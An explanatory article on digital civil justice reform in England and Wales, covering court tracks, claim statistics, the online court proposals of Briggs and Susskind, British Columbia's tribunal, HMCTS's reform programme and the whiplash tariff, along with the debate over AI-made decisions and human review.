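# Digital civil justice reform in England and Wales and proposals for AI-made decisions

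## The civil courts and the ways a machine can take part in a decision

England and Wales share a single system of courts for civil disputes, in which one person or organisation asks a judge to make another pay money, return property or stop doing something. Since the mid-2010s, the government and the judges have moved much of that system online. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 created the Online Procedure Rule Committee (OPRC) to write the rules for online proceedings. Some senior judges have also suggested that artificial intelligence could decide certain civil disputes. Their suggestions have drawn objections, and much of the argument is about what a person who loses a case decided by a machine could then ask a human judge to do.

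In a civil claim the claimant sues, the defendant answers, and the judge decides whether the claimant's version is more likely than not to be true. The criminal courts apply a higher standard of proof. Juries hardly ever sit in civil cases. Most claims go to the County Court, which since 2014 has been one national court with hearing centres around the country. District judges hear its smaller cases and circuit judges its larger ones. The High Court takes the more valuable and difficult disputes, along with some particular types of case, such as most defamation claims. A claimant can start an ordinary money claim there only if it is worth more than £100,000, though for personal injury the threshold is £50,000.

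Once a defendant disputes a claim, a judge or court officer allocates it to one of four tracks, mainly by value. The small claims track takes most claims up to £10,000, with lower limits for personal injury and for tenants' complaints about disrepair. Claims between £10,000 and £25,000 normally go to the fast track, where the trial should last no more than a day. The intermediate track covers claims up to £100,000 that need no more than three days of trial and two expert witnesses a side. Larger or more complicated claims go to the multi-track, where the judge has the most freedom to set the timetable. The track determines how formal the hearing is and how much of the winner's legal bill the loser has to pay.

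The Lady Chief Justice heads the judiciary of England and Wales. The Master of the Rolls is the judge who heads civil justice and chairs the Civil Justice Council, which recommends changes to the civil system. The Lord Chancellor is the government minister responsible for the courts, and HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS) is the government agency that runs them, including their buildings and software.

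### An unpaid invoice of £3,000

Suppose a joiner fits a kitchen, sends the homeowner an invoice for £3,000 and hears nothing. The court expects the joiner to write first, setting out the debt and giving the homeowner a chance to pay or explain. If that fails, the joiner pays a fee and issues a claim form, on paper or through Online Civil Money Claims, the HMCTS website for such debts. The joiner has to give the facts that support the claim and sign a statement that they are true.

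The homeowner has 14 days to respond after receiving those particulars, and can usually get another 14 by formally acknowledging the claim. The homeowner can pay, admit all or part of the debt, or file a defence. A homeowner who does none of these risks a default judgment, which the court enters for the sum claimed at the joiner's request, without anyone considering the quality of the kitchen. A homeowner who finds out later can apply to have the judgment set aside, but must normally show a real prospect of defending the claim or some other good reason for reopening it.

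The homeowner might instead file a defence saying that the joiner cut the worktop too short, that a replacement will cost £600, and that the debt is therefore £2,400 at most. A bare denial would not be enough, because a defence has to answer the claim. Both sides fill in a questionnaire about the case, which at this value belongs on the small claims track. In May 2024 the courts began to require a free telephone mediation appointment in most disputed small money claims. This followed the Court of Appeal's 2023 decision in *Churchill v Merthyr Tydfil County Borough Council* that courts may order unwilling parties to try to settle.

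If the joiner and the homeowner still disagree, a district judge hears the case. The hearing is fairly informal, and the judge asks many of the questions. People often come without a lawyer, since the winner can rarely recover a lawyer's fees. If both sides agree, the judge can decide on the documents alone. Either way, the judge has to decide whether the worktop was short, what the joiner had promised, and whether £600 is a fair price for putting it right. No formula will settle these questions. The loser can ask for permission to appeal to a circuit judge.

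If the homeowner does not pay the £2,400 judgment, the joiner has to go back to the court and choose a method of enforcement, such as sending bailiffs to seize goods or having the homeowner's employer deduct the money from wages. An unpaid judgment can also stay on a public register for six years and damage the homeowner's credit record. A quicker ruling, whether from a judge or a machine, would do little for a joiner whose customer has no money.

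### How many claims there are, and how long they take

In April to June 2026 the County Court received 571,250 new claims, 11% more than a year earlier and the most in any quarter since the present series began in 2009. Neil Rose (2026) reports these Ministry of Justice figures in *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*, along with the ministry's view that the growth probably came from companies pursuing drivers over parking on private land. Money and damages claims made up 91% of the total. About 245,000 claims, more than two in five, were for less than £500, so the joiner's £3,000 invoice is well above the usual size.

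Few of these cases end with a judge deciding between two accounts. Rose reports that the courts entered 368,000 judgments in the same quarter, 94% of them default judgments. The other 22,000 or so include judgments that followed an admission as well as those that followed a hearing. Over the whole of 2025 the civil courts gave 1,202,109 judgments, 111,077 more than in 2024, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Data*. Judgments are an imperfect guide to how many claims people fight, because many defended claims settle and some end when a judge dismisses them. Even so, the great majority of judgments already involve no weighing of evidence, so an AI that could weigh it would be useful only in the small contested remainder, unless more people defended claims because the process was faster and cheaper.

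Those remaining claims face the long waits. The median small claim that reached trial took 41 weeks from issue to trial, slightly longer than a year before. A joiner who issued a small claim at the start of March could expect a hearing around the middle of December. The median for the other three tracks together was 55.9 weeks, 6.1 weeks shorter than a year before. A minority of very slow cases raises the means to 48.5 weeks for small claims and 69.1 weeks for the other tracks, both still about nine weeks longer than at the end of 2019, before the pandemic.

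Delays also vary considerably by region, which national figures don't show. Damian Bradley, a partner at Express Solicitors, which acts for injured claimants, reports the firm's own regional analysis in Legal Futures' *Don’t be fooled by the civil court statistics* (2026). It puts delays at 193 days in Yorkshire, 309 in London and 488 at the court in Canterbury. One firm's caseload is not a representative sample of the country, and the firm has an interest in faster trials, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Bradley says hearings are often postponed because there are too few judges, particularly in the South East and South West.

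The House of Commons Justice Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Ministry of Justice, published *Work of the County Court* in July 2025. *Work of the County Court* found the court dysfunctional and criticised its long delays, its difficulty recruiting and keeping judges and staff, and its awkward mixture of paper files and digital systems. The committee asked the government for a root-and-branch review. Several of these faults would remain even if an AI system produced rulings in seconds, as would problems such as missing files and unanswered telephone calls. The case for using one therefore depends partly on how much of the 41 weeks is spent waiting for a judge.

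### Five levels of machine involvement

The term "AI judge" can mean very different things. Software can be involved in the joiner's claim at five levels, which differ more in who makes the final decision than in how capable the software is. The same language model could summarise the file for a judge in one court and issue the binding ruling in another.

Fixed-rule automation is the oldest and simplest level. Somebody writes a rule in advance, and the software gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Such a program could check that the homeowner's time to respond has run out, confirm that no defence has arrived and enter a default judgment. It could also add interest, and anyone could check the calculation. At 8% a year, a rate that claimants commonly ask for on a debt like this one, the interest on £3,000 is £240 a year, or about 66p a day. After 41 weeks the homeowner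 would owe about £189 on top of the invoice. The program could not decide whether the worktop was too short, because nobody can write a rule for that in advance.

Simple software can still do serious harm. Bradley describes a claim on the Damages Claims Portal, the HMCTS online service for compensation claims, which already had a trial date when the parties made two further applications. The system wrongly listed the applications as trials, which produced a false deadline for paying a hearing fee. When nobody paid, the portal struck out the whole claim, ending the case without a trial. Correcting this took two months, and the loss of the original trial date delayed the case by another six. This is one side's account of its own case, but it is plausible because the civil rules do end a claim automatically when the claimant fails to pay the trial fee. By Bradley's account, the software applied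 that rule to a wrong entry in the record and so made one of what Legal Futures prints as "hard‑coded decisions that no judge ever intended". A right to have a person correct the software's mistakes is less useful when that person is hard to reach, and Bradley also complains of hour-long waits on the central helpline, where staff could not open the portal's documents, and of two-week waits for answers to written queries.

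At the next level, AI helps with reading or drafting, but a judge still decides the case. The joiner and the homeowner might send in eighty pages of messages, photographs and quotations between them. An AI system could arrange these by date, summarise each side's position, or turn the judge's notes into readable paragraphs once the judge has reached a conclusion. Unlike the interest calculation, a summary has no single correct form, and the software may leave things out. Suppose it omits a message in which the homeowner, having seen the short worktop, told the joiner to fit it anyway. A judge who relies on the summary instead of reading the original file will decide the case without that message, and the judge and the parties may never notice.

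With human sign-off, the AI system proposes the result as well. It reads the claim, the defence and the evidence and drafts a complete decision, finding that the worktop was short and that £600 is a reasonable price for replacing it, and ordering the homeowner to pay £2,400. The draft has no legal force until a person approves it, and that person can change or reject it. The decision is formally theirs, but how far they actually make it depends on what they do before signing. A district judge who reads all eighty pages and thinks the case through will save some typing and perhaps not much else. A judge with five minutes for each draft will get through far more cases, but it is then hard to say in what sense the judge has decided them. Saving more time makes the check less independent, and a court can say that "a human approves every decision" however it balances the two. The person signing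 could also be a legally trained court officer instead of a judge, which matters too.

An AI-made decision open to human review takes effect without anyone's approval. Once the system rules, the homeowner owes £2,400 unless a person later changes the ruling. The losing party has to ask for that review, within a time limit and possibly for a fee, whereas under human sign-off the court has to provide a person for every case.

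The form of review determines what the homeowner can argue. In a human rehearing, a judge decides the case afresh, without deferring to the machine's decision. The homeowner can say that the result is wrong, and the joiner has to prove the debt again. An appeal with permission is much narrower. The homeowner must first persuade a court to allow it, and must then point to an error, such as the system misreading the contract. Believing that the replacement will really cost £800 would probably not be enough. Proposals that promise "a right to go to a human judge" can mean either form of review.

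Any review that happens only on request has a further weakness, because many people may not ask for one. Default judgments dominate the County Court because a great many defendants never respond to a claim. Some have no defence, while others may be ill, frightened or living at a different address. Such people seem unlikely to challenge a machine's ruling reliably. A low rate of challenge would therefore not show, by itself, whether the rulings were good or the losers had given up. The supply of judges also matters. If a rehearing went into the present queue for small claims trials, the homeowner might wait most of a year for it, and the scheme would need a rule on whether the joiner could send in the bailiffs in the meantime.

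Lastly, an AI-made decision could be final. The homeowner would owe £2,400, the joiner could go straight to enforcement, and no judge would look at the worktop. It matters considerably whether the parties chose this arrangement. Two businesses might agree in their contract to accept a machine's ruling, much as businesses now agree to private arbitration, but Parliament might instead impose the arrangement on everyone with a claim below a certain value, leaving the homeowner no chance to refuse. Complete finality would also be unusual in English law. Even where a statute gives no appeal, people can often ask the High Court for judicial review, in which the court decides whether a public body acted lawfully but does not reconsider the merits of its decision. The High Court received 1,328 such applications in April to June 2026, Rose reports, up 42% on the year before. If Parliament made a machine's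 rulings final, it would have to specify in the Act whether judicial review remained available, and the courts have historically interpreted attempts to exclude it very narrowly.

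## The online court proposed in 2015 and 2016

In February 2015 an advisory group of the Civil Justice Council, chaired by Richard Susskind, who has written about computers and the law since the 1980s, proposed an internet-based court for low-value civil claims. The group's report, *Online Dispute Resolution for Low Value Civil Claims*, divided the court's work into three tiers. In the first, software would help people understand and set out their problem. In the second, facilitators would try to help the two sides reach an agreement. In the third, judges would decide the remaining cases online.

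JUSTICE, a law reform charity, endorsed the idea of an online court two months later, and HMCTS began to design one. In July 2015 the Lord Chief Justice and the Master of the Rolls asked Lord Justice Briggs, then a Court of Appeal judge and now a Supreme Court judge, to review the structure of the civil courts. In his interim report, *Civil Courts Structure Review*, Briggs (2015) called the online court the most radical and important structural change he had to consider. His final report followed in July 2016.

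In both designs a judge gave the final ruling on a contested claim, but the designs differed on where the judge would do so. Brooke (2016), a retired judge who had once run the courts' modernisation programme, observed in *A Future Online Civil Court* that Susskind's group expected no case to end with a traditional courthouse hearing. Briggs kept such hearings as a last resort. Susskind's group did not object, and welcomed the recommendations "wholeheartedly" in its formal response, the Civil Justice Council's *CJC ODR Advisory Group response to Lord Justice Briggs Report*.

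### A court for people without lawyers

Briggs's main reason was cost. He was almost completely confident that paying lawyers on both sides nearly always costs too much relative to the amount at stake in claims of up to £25,000. The government had also withdrawn legal aid from most civil cases, which left more people to represent themselves under rules that only lawyers could follow. Putting the existing forms on a website would not help them much. Briggs wanted a separate court with its own short rules, and a mainly lay committee to supervise the drafting, because he thought the lawyers' culture of the existing courts was too entrenched to reform from within. The OPRC later grew out of that suggestion.

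Briggs's worked example is close to the joiner's case, with the householder suing the builder. She opens the court's website and selects "Builder" from a list that also includes her bank, her holiday company and her neighbour. The software asks whether the dispute is about quality, price or delay, and chooses its next questions based on her answer. It prompts her to photograph the written contract with her phone and upload it. It then generates a draft claim, which she corrects and certifies as true, and the builder answers similar questions to produce a defence. The software follows fixed rules throughout. District judges hearing small claims told Briggs that the key facts often remained "buried in the minds of the litigants" on the day of trial, whereas this process would give the judge an orderly file at the outset.

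The website would also explain the basic law, but only in general terms. It might tell the householder that a builder must work with reasonable care, without telling her whether her builder had done so. Astin pointed out in *‘Navigation without lawyers’*, a summary of the final report for legal advisers, that much would depend on how far users had to apply the general law to their own facts.

If the claim and defence did not produce a settlement, a case officer employed by HMCTS would manage the case and offer conciliation, which either side could refuse. Briggs considered two models for conciliation. The County Court's small claims mediators were former back-office staff with no legal qualifications. They made a series of telephone calls to the two sides over about an hour, handled four or five cases a day, and settled around 70% of them. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints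 against banks and insurers, used adjudicators who wrote a reasoned opinion on who should win. They resolved more than 80% of complaints without passing them to an ombudsman. Briggs provisionally preferred mediation, partly because he doubted that people would give a case officer's opinion as much weight as a judge's. Astin writes that by the final report, Briggs wanted case officers to have legal qualifications and only judges to evaluate the merits.

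In the last stage, a district judge or deputy would decide the case on the documents or at a hearing held by telephone, by video or face to face. A hearing might cover only one disputed point on which the judge needed to hear witnesses. With no lawyers to explain the law, the judge would have to find it and ask most of the questions.

Briggs's consultees suggested upper limits on the value of the court's claims ranging from £2,000 to more than £100,000. He proposed starting at £10,000 and later raising the limit to £25,000. Claims for possession of homes would stay outside the court, at least at first, as would most injury claims above the small claims limit. He wanted the court to become compulsory for claims within its scope, because utilities and other large creditors could otherwise keep suing in the County Court, where their lawyers gave them an advantage. The court could become compulsory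 only once people who struggled with computers had reliable help. Discussion at a forum in December 2015 suggested that such people might make up well over half of those already in court without a lawyer.

### Why a judge had to decide

When HMCTS began its design work in 2015, it left open whether case officers, who were civil servants, might become a junior class of judge, with power to decide disputed rights subject to review or appeal. By the end of the year, its designers and the judges advising them had broadly agreed that case officers should not have this role, however small the claim. Briggs reported that the overwhelming majority of the people he consulted took the same view. He wrote that people come to court for a judge to determine their rights by applying the law, and that a determination by anyone else, "even subject to appeal, is not what the civil courts are for".

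Briggs argued from the purpose of a court. He did not argue that case officers would make more mistakes than district judges, though he may have believed that. On his view, an AI-made decision would be out of place in a court even if the system were more accurate than the judge. Anyone who accepts his premise has to reject such decisions in the courts altogether or explain why a program may do what a trained official may not.

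The principle did not cover every decision, however. Court officers had for years entered default judgments, which made up the great majority of County Court judgments, and Briggs was content for them to continue. Officers also assessed legal bills of up to £50,000, twice the value of the largest claim the online court would take. At the national centre for bulk claims, an officer would use a spreadsheet of the debtor's means to propose a rate for paying off an admitted debt. The proposal took effect unless somebody objected, in which case a judge decided. About 90% went through without objection. This procedure resembles an AI-made decision with review on request, although a person made the decision and the question was narrow.

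Briggs also considered how people should challenge a case officer's decision on matters such as timetables. Everyone agreed that they should not need permission. He thought a review too weak, since the judge might interfere only if the officer was clearly wrong, and an appeal unsuitable. The remaining option was a rehearing, in which a human judge would consider the matter afresh. The reformers of 2015 were therefore ready to give litigants more protection against a civil servant's procedural ruling than an appeal with permission would give them against a machine's ruling on the whole claim.

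### What the lawyers objected to

The Bar Council, which represents barristers, warned that a court without lawyers would build two classes of justice into the system, because people with money would still hire lawyers while others could neither afford one nor recover the cost if they won. It also complained that case officers would decide claims, although Briggs's text plainly ruled this out.

According to Astin, Briggs's final report called it a misconception that the court would offer second-class justice to people with unimportant claims. He argued that £25,000 was at least a year's take-home pay for the average person, and that the court was worth building because ordinary people could not pursue such sums at a sensible cost. He repeated that judges would make every decision about substantive rights. As a concession, he recommended that winners recover a fixed sum for early legal advice.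 The Law Society of Scotland reported that the solicitors' Law Society was pleased with this, while the Bar's chairman continued to warn of two-tier justice. Neither side really answered the other, because Briggs was comparing the online court with having no remedy, and the Bar was comparing it with having a barrister.

Another of the Bar Council's objections is more relevant to later proposals for AI. It argued that a judge can properly assess a witness's credibility only when the witness gives evidence in person, and cited an unsuccessful attempt at cross-examination by video in the Trade Marks Registry. It therefore wanted cases with contested facts to move out of the online court. This would have removed the joiner's claim and most others that needed a judge. Briggs's arrangement, which limited the hearing to points that depended on live evidence, seems better than removing the whole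 case. But it requires a judge who can call the parties in, and the Bar's objection would apply in full to a system that ruled only on uploaded documents. The Bar acknowledged its own interest in the matter, since claims under £25,000 provide young barristers with much of their work and training.

Other critics doubted that the government could build the software. The London Solicitors Litigation Association named this as its greatest concern, according to Legal Futures' survey of the responses, *Lawyers line up arguments against Online Court*. Brooke had reason to sympathise, since the Treasury had refused to fund his plans in 2002 and HMCTS was now attempting two large reforms at once with £730 million. Briggs pointed to the success of online vehicle tax and personal tax returns. The Bar Council replied that people use most online services for short transactions with a definite result,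 and that litigation is far more complicated. This was a fair point, and the false trial fee on the Damages Claims Portal is the sort of failure one would expect from that complexity.

Some responses were more favourable. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives said the complexity of the existing system already deterred people with claims. Roger Smith, who wrote the Legal Education Foundation's response, called the court a chance to reform the system for a generation, provided that HMCTS introduced it gradually and kept the old courts running alongside it. He advised finding the court's limits by experiment rather than fixing them in advance.

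### British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal

Both 2015 reports cited precedents from the Netherlands and the Canadian province of British Columbia. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal had not yet opened, so the reports cited its design before there was evidence of how it worked. According to the tribunal's *About the CRT*, it took its first cases, which were disputes in jointly owned apartment buildings, on 13 July 2016, the month of Briggs's final report. It began taking small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars in June 2017.

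The process closely resembles Briggs's. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *The CRT Process*, a person starts with a free online guide called the Solution Explorer, makes a claim, and can negotiate with the other side on a private platform. If that fails, a case manager tries to help them agree. If they still cannot, an independent tribunal member decides, and the winner can enforce the decision like a court order. But outside motor accident claims, a party needs permission to have a lawyer, according to the law firm Alexander Holburn's *CRT 101*, whereas Briggs would have let anyone bring one at their own expense.

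By 31 March 2026 the tribunal had closed 50,332 disputes. The parties had settled or withdrawn 45% of them, 23% had ended in default decisions, and tribunal members had decided 24%. The published totals do not account for the remaining 9% or so. The Legal Education Foundation reported a lower share of decisions in the first months, about 15% of small claims, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 24% covers every type of dispute. People had also used the Solution Explorer 334,702 times, more than five times for each claim the tribunal received. Some of those users probably learned enough to resolve the problem themselves, and others may have given up, but the session count does not show how many did either.

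In its *CRT Annual Report 2024/2025*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal acknowledged a significant backlog, which it attributed to rising numbers of disputes and limited funding. Guided forms and negotiation had kept a large share of cases from reaching its members, but it still lacked the money to deal with the rest on time. This is probably the most useful evidence from British Columbia for someone who wants machines to decide cases, though it also supports paying for more tribunal members.

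### Susskind's argument from outcomes

Susskind developed the theory behind his 2015 proposal in *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019). ICLR's *Book review* recounts his story of a power tool manufacturer that teaches recruits that customers want a hole in the wall, not a drill. By the same reasoning, litigants "do not really want courts, judges, lawyers, rules of procedure, and the rest". They want to be free of their problem, or to have someone resolve it fairly. Susskind sees no reason to protect the old method if another can deliver that result.

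The argument supports replacing a hearing with an exchange of written messages. Taken at face value, it also supports replacing the judge, but Susskind did not argue for that in 2019. In an *ABA Journal* interview, partly reproduced in Christian's *Online courts, the future of justice and being bold in 2020*, he defined online judging as a system in which human judges, not artificial intelligence, decide cases on written submissions.

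Susskind was less restrained in a public lecture the following year. Legal Futures' *Susskind advocates role of AI in transforming courts* reports that he expected AI first to guide people through the court process, then to predict the likely result of a case at an early stage. Later, its predictions might themselves become "binding determinations", a step he called the most controversial. The ombudsman's adjudicators whom Briggs had visited worked in a similar way. They asked themselves what an ombudsman would do with the complaint, and most people accepted the answer. A dissatisfied customer could still go to the ombudsman or to court, and that right matters as much now as it did then. Briggs doubted that the method would transfer to the courts, because an ombudsman's office can develop a house view of familiar complaints, while the civil courts apply the letter of the law to a much wider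 variety of disputes. That doubt has weakened since 2015, because a language model trained on a vast number of documents may cope with variety better than an office of adjudicators.

By 2026 Susskind had extended the argument to human judgement. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, reports that in a new edition of an earlier book he describes judgement as only the human way of handling uncertainty. Susskind argues that machines handle uncertainty too, by drawing on far more data than any one person's experience, so the objection that they lack judgement "falls away". He expects generative AI to be reliable for most practical purposes by the early 2030s, with most systems needing no human supervision, and thinks that keeping a human in the loop would more likely make the results worse. He was writing about legal work in general, but if his prediction held for judging, human sign-off would slow the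 courts and introduce errors.

The comparison with the drill leaves out the difficulty of checking a judgment. A householder can look at the hole, but often nobody can inspect a judgment and see whether it is right, because the disputed fact is what the court was there to find. Briggs (2026) gave a small example in a speech that April. When he last tried ChatGPT and Google's AI, they gave him opposite answers that looked equally persuasive. This is hardly decisive, because he expects such systems to improve and judges also disagree with one another. But it does mean that anyone who wants to compare outcomes has to say how to recognise a good one.

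The drill analogy also leaves out the losing party. The customer chose to buy the drill, but the homeowner did not choose to be sued and may have to pay £2,400 under a ruling that only the joiner wanted. The loser may care more than the winner about who made the ruling and why. Susskind accepts a similar point in criminal law, where he thinks society may regard human involvement as intrinsically important. He would need a further argument to limit that exception to crime, since a civil court can also take away a person's home.

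## The online services for money claims and whiplash claims

HMCTS added websites to the existing courts rather than opening the separate court that Briggs had designed. Claims made on these websites follow the ordinary civil rules, with some adaptations. The motor insurance industry built another service, for whiplash injuries from road accidents, on behalf of the Ministry of Justice. On both the court websites and the whiplash service, people reach binding outcomes about money without a judge, and some steps involve no human judgement.

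### The reform programme, 2016 to 2025

The court websites came out of a programme that HMCTS launched in 2016 to modernise the criminal, civil and family courts and the tribunals. HMCTS planned to replace paper files and ageing computer systems, hold fewer hearings in courtrooms, give up buildings, and run the administration from a few central offices with fewer staff. The National Audit Office's *Progress on the courts and tribunals reform programme* (2023) reports 44 projects and a budget of £1.3 billion, about 10% more than the original budget. HMCTS expected the programme to save £220 million a year.

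HMCTS originally planned to complete the programme in four years. Before the end of 2016 it had extended the timetable to six years, and in 2019 it moved the end date to December 2023. In a third reset, in March 2023, it delayed most projects to March 2024 and common platform, the new case management system for the criminal courts, to March 2025, when the programme closed.

HMCTS also scaled back the plan. In 2019 it removed a scheme to overhaul compliance and enforcement, along with a project for the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who lack mental capacity. It later cut the number of central offices from eight to five. By September 2019 it had closed 127 of the 156 courts and tribunals it intended to close, and it paused further closures during the pandemic because it needed the rooms. Civil justice was among the last areas to change. In November 2022 HMCTS was still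 planning and designing some of the civil projects, and it had paused the online service for possession claims, in which landlords and lenders seek to recover homes.

The auditors were most worried about common platform. In September 2022 HMCTS found that the system had failed to notify other agencies of required actions in roughly 3,000 cases. This affected only a small number of outcomes, but 35 people went without the electronic tags they should have been wearing. The fault lay in the software, which didn't pass the results on, rather than in anyone's decision. The Damages Claims Portal later made a similar clerical error when it turned two ordinary applications into trials.

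The auditors also found that HMCTS counted a project as complete once the service was usable, even if parts of the original design were missing. For example, it counted online divorce and probate as complete although staff still had to step in manually in a significant proportion of cases. In April to June 2022, resolving a case in the wholly or partly reformed services cost between 19% and 146% more than HMCTS had expected. HMCTS could not separate the effect of the reforms from everything else happening in the courts, and accepted that the savings it had claimed might be inaccurate. It also found that divorce and probate cases took longer for users from ethnic minorities, but had not yet worked out why.

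The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, took up the auditors' findings in *Progress on the courts and tribunals reform programme*. The MPs concluded that nobody could fully assess whether the programme was good value, because HMCTS had not recorded all the programme's costs. Its latest business case, for instance, omitted what the Crown Prosecution Service had spent on connecting to common platform. The MPs were also concerned that HMCTS did not yet understand how the changes affected people's access to justice. In its published reply, the government accepted all six recommendations. It still expected the full savings, by then £227 million a year, but not until the end of 2026-27.

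The government's best evidence of savings was the cost of processing a divorce, which had fallen by 44%, from £121 before the pandemic to £68 in early 2023. This suggests that moving a routine application online can save a good deal. But most divorces are uncontested, so they are closer to a default judgment than to the dispute over the kitchen worktop. Unit costs also fall when the same office handles more cases. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what a service would save on disputes that somebody has to resolve.

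### A money claim from the website to an admission

To claim through Online Civil Money Claims, the joiner enters both sides' details, the sum, any interest, a short account of the dispute and a timeline, and then pays the fee. The website can calculate the interest and require every box to be filled in, but it cannot verify that the joiner fitted a kitchen. HMCTS notifies the homeowner, who can respond on the same site within the usual time limit.

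If the homeowner doesn't respond within the time limit, the joiner can also request a default judgment online. A program can check whether the conditions for a default judgment are met, but the record contains only the address the joiner supplied, and the homeowner may have moved out last year.

An admission triggers a longer series of fixed rules, set out in Part 14 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which the Ministry of Justice publishes online. A programmer could turn most of them into code without asking a lawyer what they meant. If the homeowner admits the whole £3,000 and the joiner asks for judgment, the court must enter it. If the two have agreed when the homeowner will pay, the judgment adopts their agreement. If they have not, and the homeowner has not asked for time to pay, the joiner names the date or the instalments. If the joiner names nothing, the whole sum is due immediately.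 If the agreed date for a first instalment passes before the court gives judgment, the homeowner has one calendar month from the judgment to pay that instalment.

The homeowner who thinks £2,400 is the right price can admit owing that amount and dispute the rest. The joiner can then tell the court that the claim continues for the other £600. Somebody then has to decide the dispute about the worktop, because the fixed rules cannot settle it.

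The rules also don't determine the outcome if the homeowner wants to withdraw the admission. Withdrawal needs the court's permission, and the rules list seven things for the court to consider, including any new evidence, how the parties have behaved, the prospects of the claim and the interests of justice. Because the list doesn't assign weights, two careful judges could consider all seven and disagree. The rules on payment dates, by contrast, produce the same result whenever they are applied correctly.

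### Who sets the instalments

When the homeowner asks for time to pay and the joiner rejects the proposed rate, the court has to set one. Software comes closest here to making a decision that could hurt either side. The homeowner must supply a statement of income, outgoings, assets and liabilities. Under rule 14.6, a court officer may then set the rate without a hearing if the debt, including interest and costs, is no more than £50,000.

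The rule contains no formula, so the calculation is not automatic. Suppose the homeowner owes £2,400, offers £50 a month, and has £200 left each month after ordinary spending. Clearing the debt would take one year at £200 a month, two years at £100, and four years at the £50 offered. Setting the payment at £100 would leave the homeowner some money for an unexpected expense, such as a broken boiler, without missing a payment. The officer has to judge how much of the £200 the homeowner should keep, whether to accept the homeowner's figure for food, and whether to expect the homeowner to use some savings first. A formula would have to settle the same questions.

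A government could settle those points in advance. It could allow a standard sum for living costs and require debtors to pay a fixed share of whatever remained, and a website could then calculate the rate in a second. In 2015, officers at the bulk claims centre were already using a spreadsheet to help them propose rates. A published formula would treat people in similar positions alike and let them check the result. But it would set the wrong rate for a debtor with an unusual expense that the standard sum did not cover, so the scheme would need to allow exceptions.

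Under the existing rules, either party can have a judge set the instalment rate again by writing to the court within 14 days of the officer's decision. Rule 14.6 does not require them to get permission or identify a mistake. The judge works from the papers unless they order a hearing. This is in substance a brief human rehearing, and it covers debts of up to five times the normal small claims limit. If circumstances change later, because the homeowner loses a job or comes into money, either side can apply to vary the instalments.

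A debtor who dislikes the instalment rate at least knows whom to write to and by when. This is better than the arrangement Bradley describes in Legal Futures for the Damages Claims Portal, where his firm had to go through a central helpline whose staff could not transfer a call to the local court unless a hearing was imminent. But the debtor has to notice the letter and act on it within two weeks. Otherwise the officer's figure stands, whether the officer thought carefully about it or took it straight from a spreadsheet.

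### Mediation and the hearing

If the homeowner defends the claim, it goes to mediation before a judge considers it. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2024), which writes the ordinary civil rules, described the scheme as an automatic referral of certain claims for a specific sum under £10,000 to a free one-hour session with HMCTS's own mediators. At first, the scheme did not cover every digital small claim. The referral follows a fixed rule based on the type and size of the claim, but the mediation does not. A mediator can find out that the joiner would accept £2,500 to settle, which neither the claim form nor the defence would reveal.

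The parties must take part in mediation but do not have to settle. The settlement rate of around 70% that Briggs reported dates from when mediation was voluntary, and parties compelled to mediate will probably settle less often. Even a much lower rate could spare the courts many hearings. It would be weaker evidence that the settlements were fair, because a joiner facing most of a year's wait for a trial may accept a poor offer just to avoid the wait.

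The hearing is the step where the joiner and the homeowner finally meet a judge, and it may become less common. In the minutes of its May meeting, the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2026) recorded a forthcoming consultation on letting a judge decide a small claim on the documents without the parties' consent. The proposal followed a pilot that the committee considered successful, and the consultation ran until 22 June 2026. (The committee's chair also expected the OPRC to take over the rules for online money and damages claims in time.)

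A judge still makes a paper decision, so the proposal respects the principle Briggs insisted on. But it removes much of what a judge can do and software cannot. At a hearing, the judge can ask the joiner why there is no photograph of the worktop before fitting, and watch the homeowner react to the answer. A judge who sees only the uploaded documents has the same material an AI system would have, so the Bar Council's old objection about assessing credibility would apply to both. If the courts come to accept that a judge can fairly decide most small claims this way, opponents of AI-made decisions will have to rely more on the judge being human and less on what happens at a hearing.

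### The whiplash portal

Whiplash claims have gone further towards fixed rules than money claims, because Parliament changed the law on what a claimant receives. Before 2021, the two sides negotiated a figure or a judge set one, based on the injury's severity and duration and on awards to earlier claimants. Many relied on the Judicial College Guidelines, a book of suggested ranges that judges compile from past awards. Some used valuation programs such as Colossus and Claims Outcome Advisor, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Post-implementation review of the Whiplash Reform Programme* (2025), a call for evidence. Software was therefore helping to value injuries well before anyone proposed that a language model do it, though a claimant could reject the software's figure and go to court.

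The Guidelines gave higher values than ordinary settlements because they drew on claims that reached court, which tended to be more complicated. A valuation system trained only on judgments would have the same bias.

The government at the time thought that there were too many whiplash claims and that they cost too much. Whiplash is hard to disprove, and insurers often found it cheaper to make an offer than to investigate the claim. Part 1 of the *Civil Liability Act 2018* defined whiplash, allowed the Lord Chancellor to set a tariff for injuries expected to last up to two years, and banned insurers, solicitors and other regulated people from inviting or making offers before they had seen medical evidence. The tariff took effect on 31 May 2021. On the same day, the small claims limit for road accident injuries rose from £1,000 to £5,000, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau opened the Official Injury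 Claim portal for claims within the new limit, which claimants can use with or without a lawyer. A claim on the portal can be worth up to £10,000, including other losses such as repairs.

If a car runs into the back of the joiner's van, the joiner enters the details of the accident on the portal, and the other driver's insurer says whether it accepts responsibility. Before the reforms, insurers or their customers accepted responsibility in about 90% of claims. An accredited medical expert then examines the joiner and writes a report predicting how long the symptoms will last. Once the insurer has the report, it can make an offer, which the joiner can accept or negotiate through the portal. If they cannot agree, a court can decide.

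For a straightforward neck injury there is little to negotiate. These are the sums for accidents on or after 31 May 2025, from the Ministry of Justice's *The whiplash tariff and guidance on minor psychological injuries* (2025):

| Expected duration | Whiplash only | With minor psychological injury |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | £275 | £300 |
| Over 3 and up to 6 months | £565 | £595 |
| Over 6 and up to 9 months | £965 | £1,025 |
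| Over 9 and up to 12 months | £1,510 | £1,595 |
| Over 12 and up to 15 months | £2,335 | £2,435 |
| Over 15 and up to 18 months | £3,445 | £3,550 |
| Over 18 and up to 24 months | £4,830 | £4,975 |

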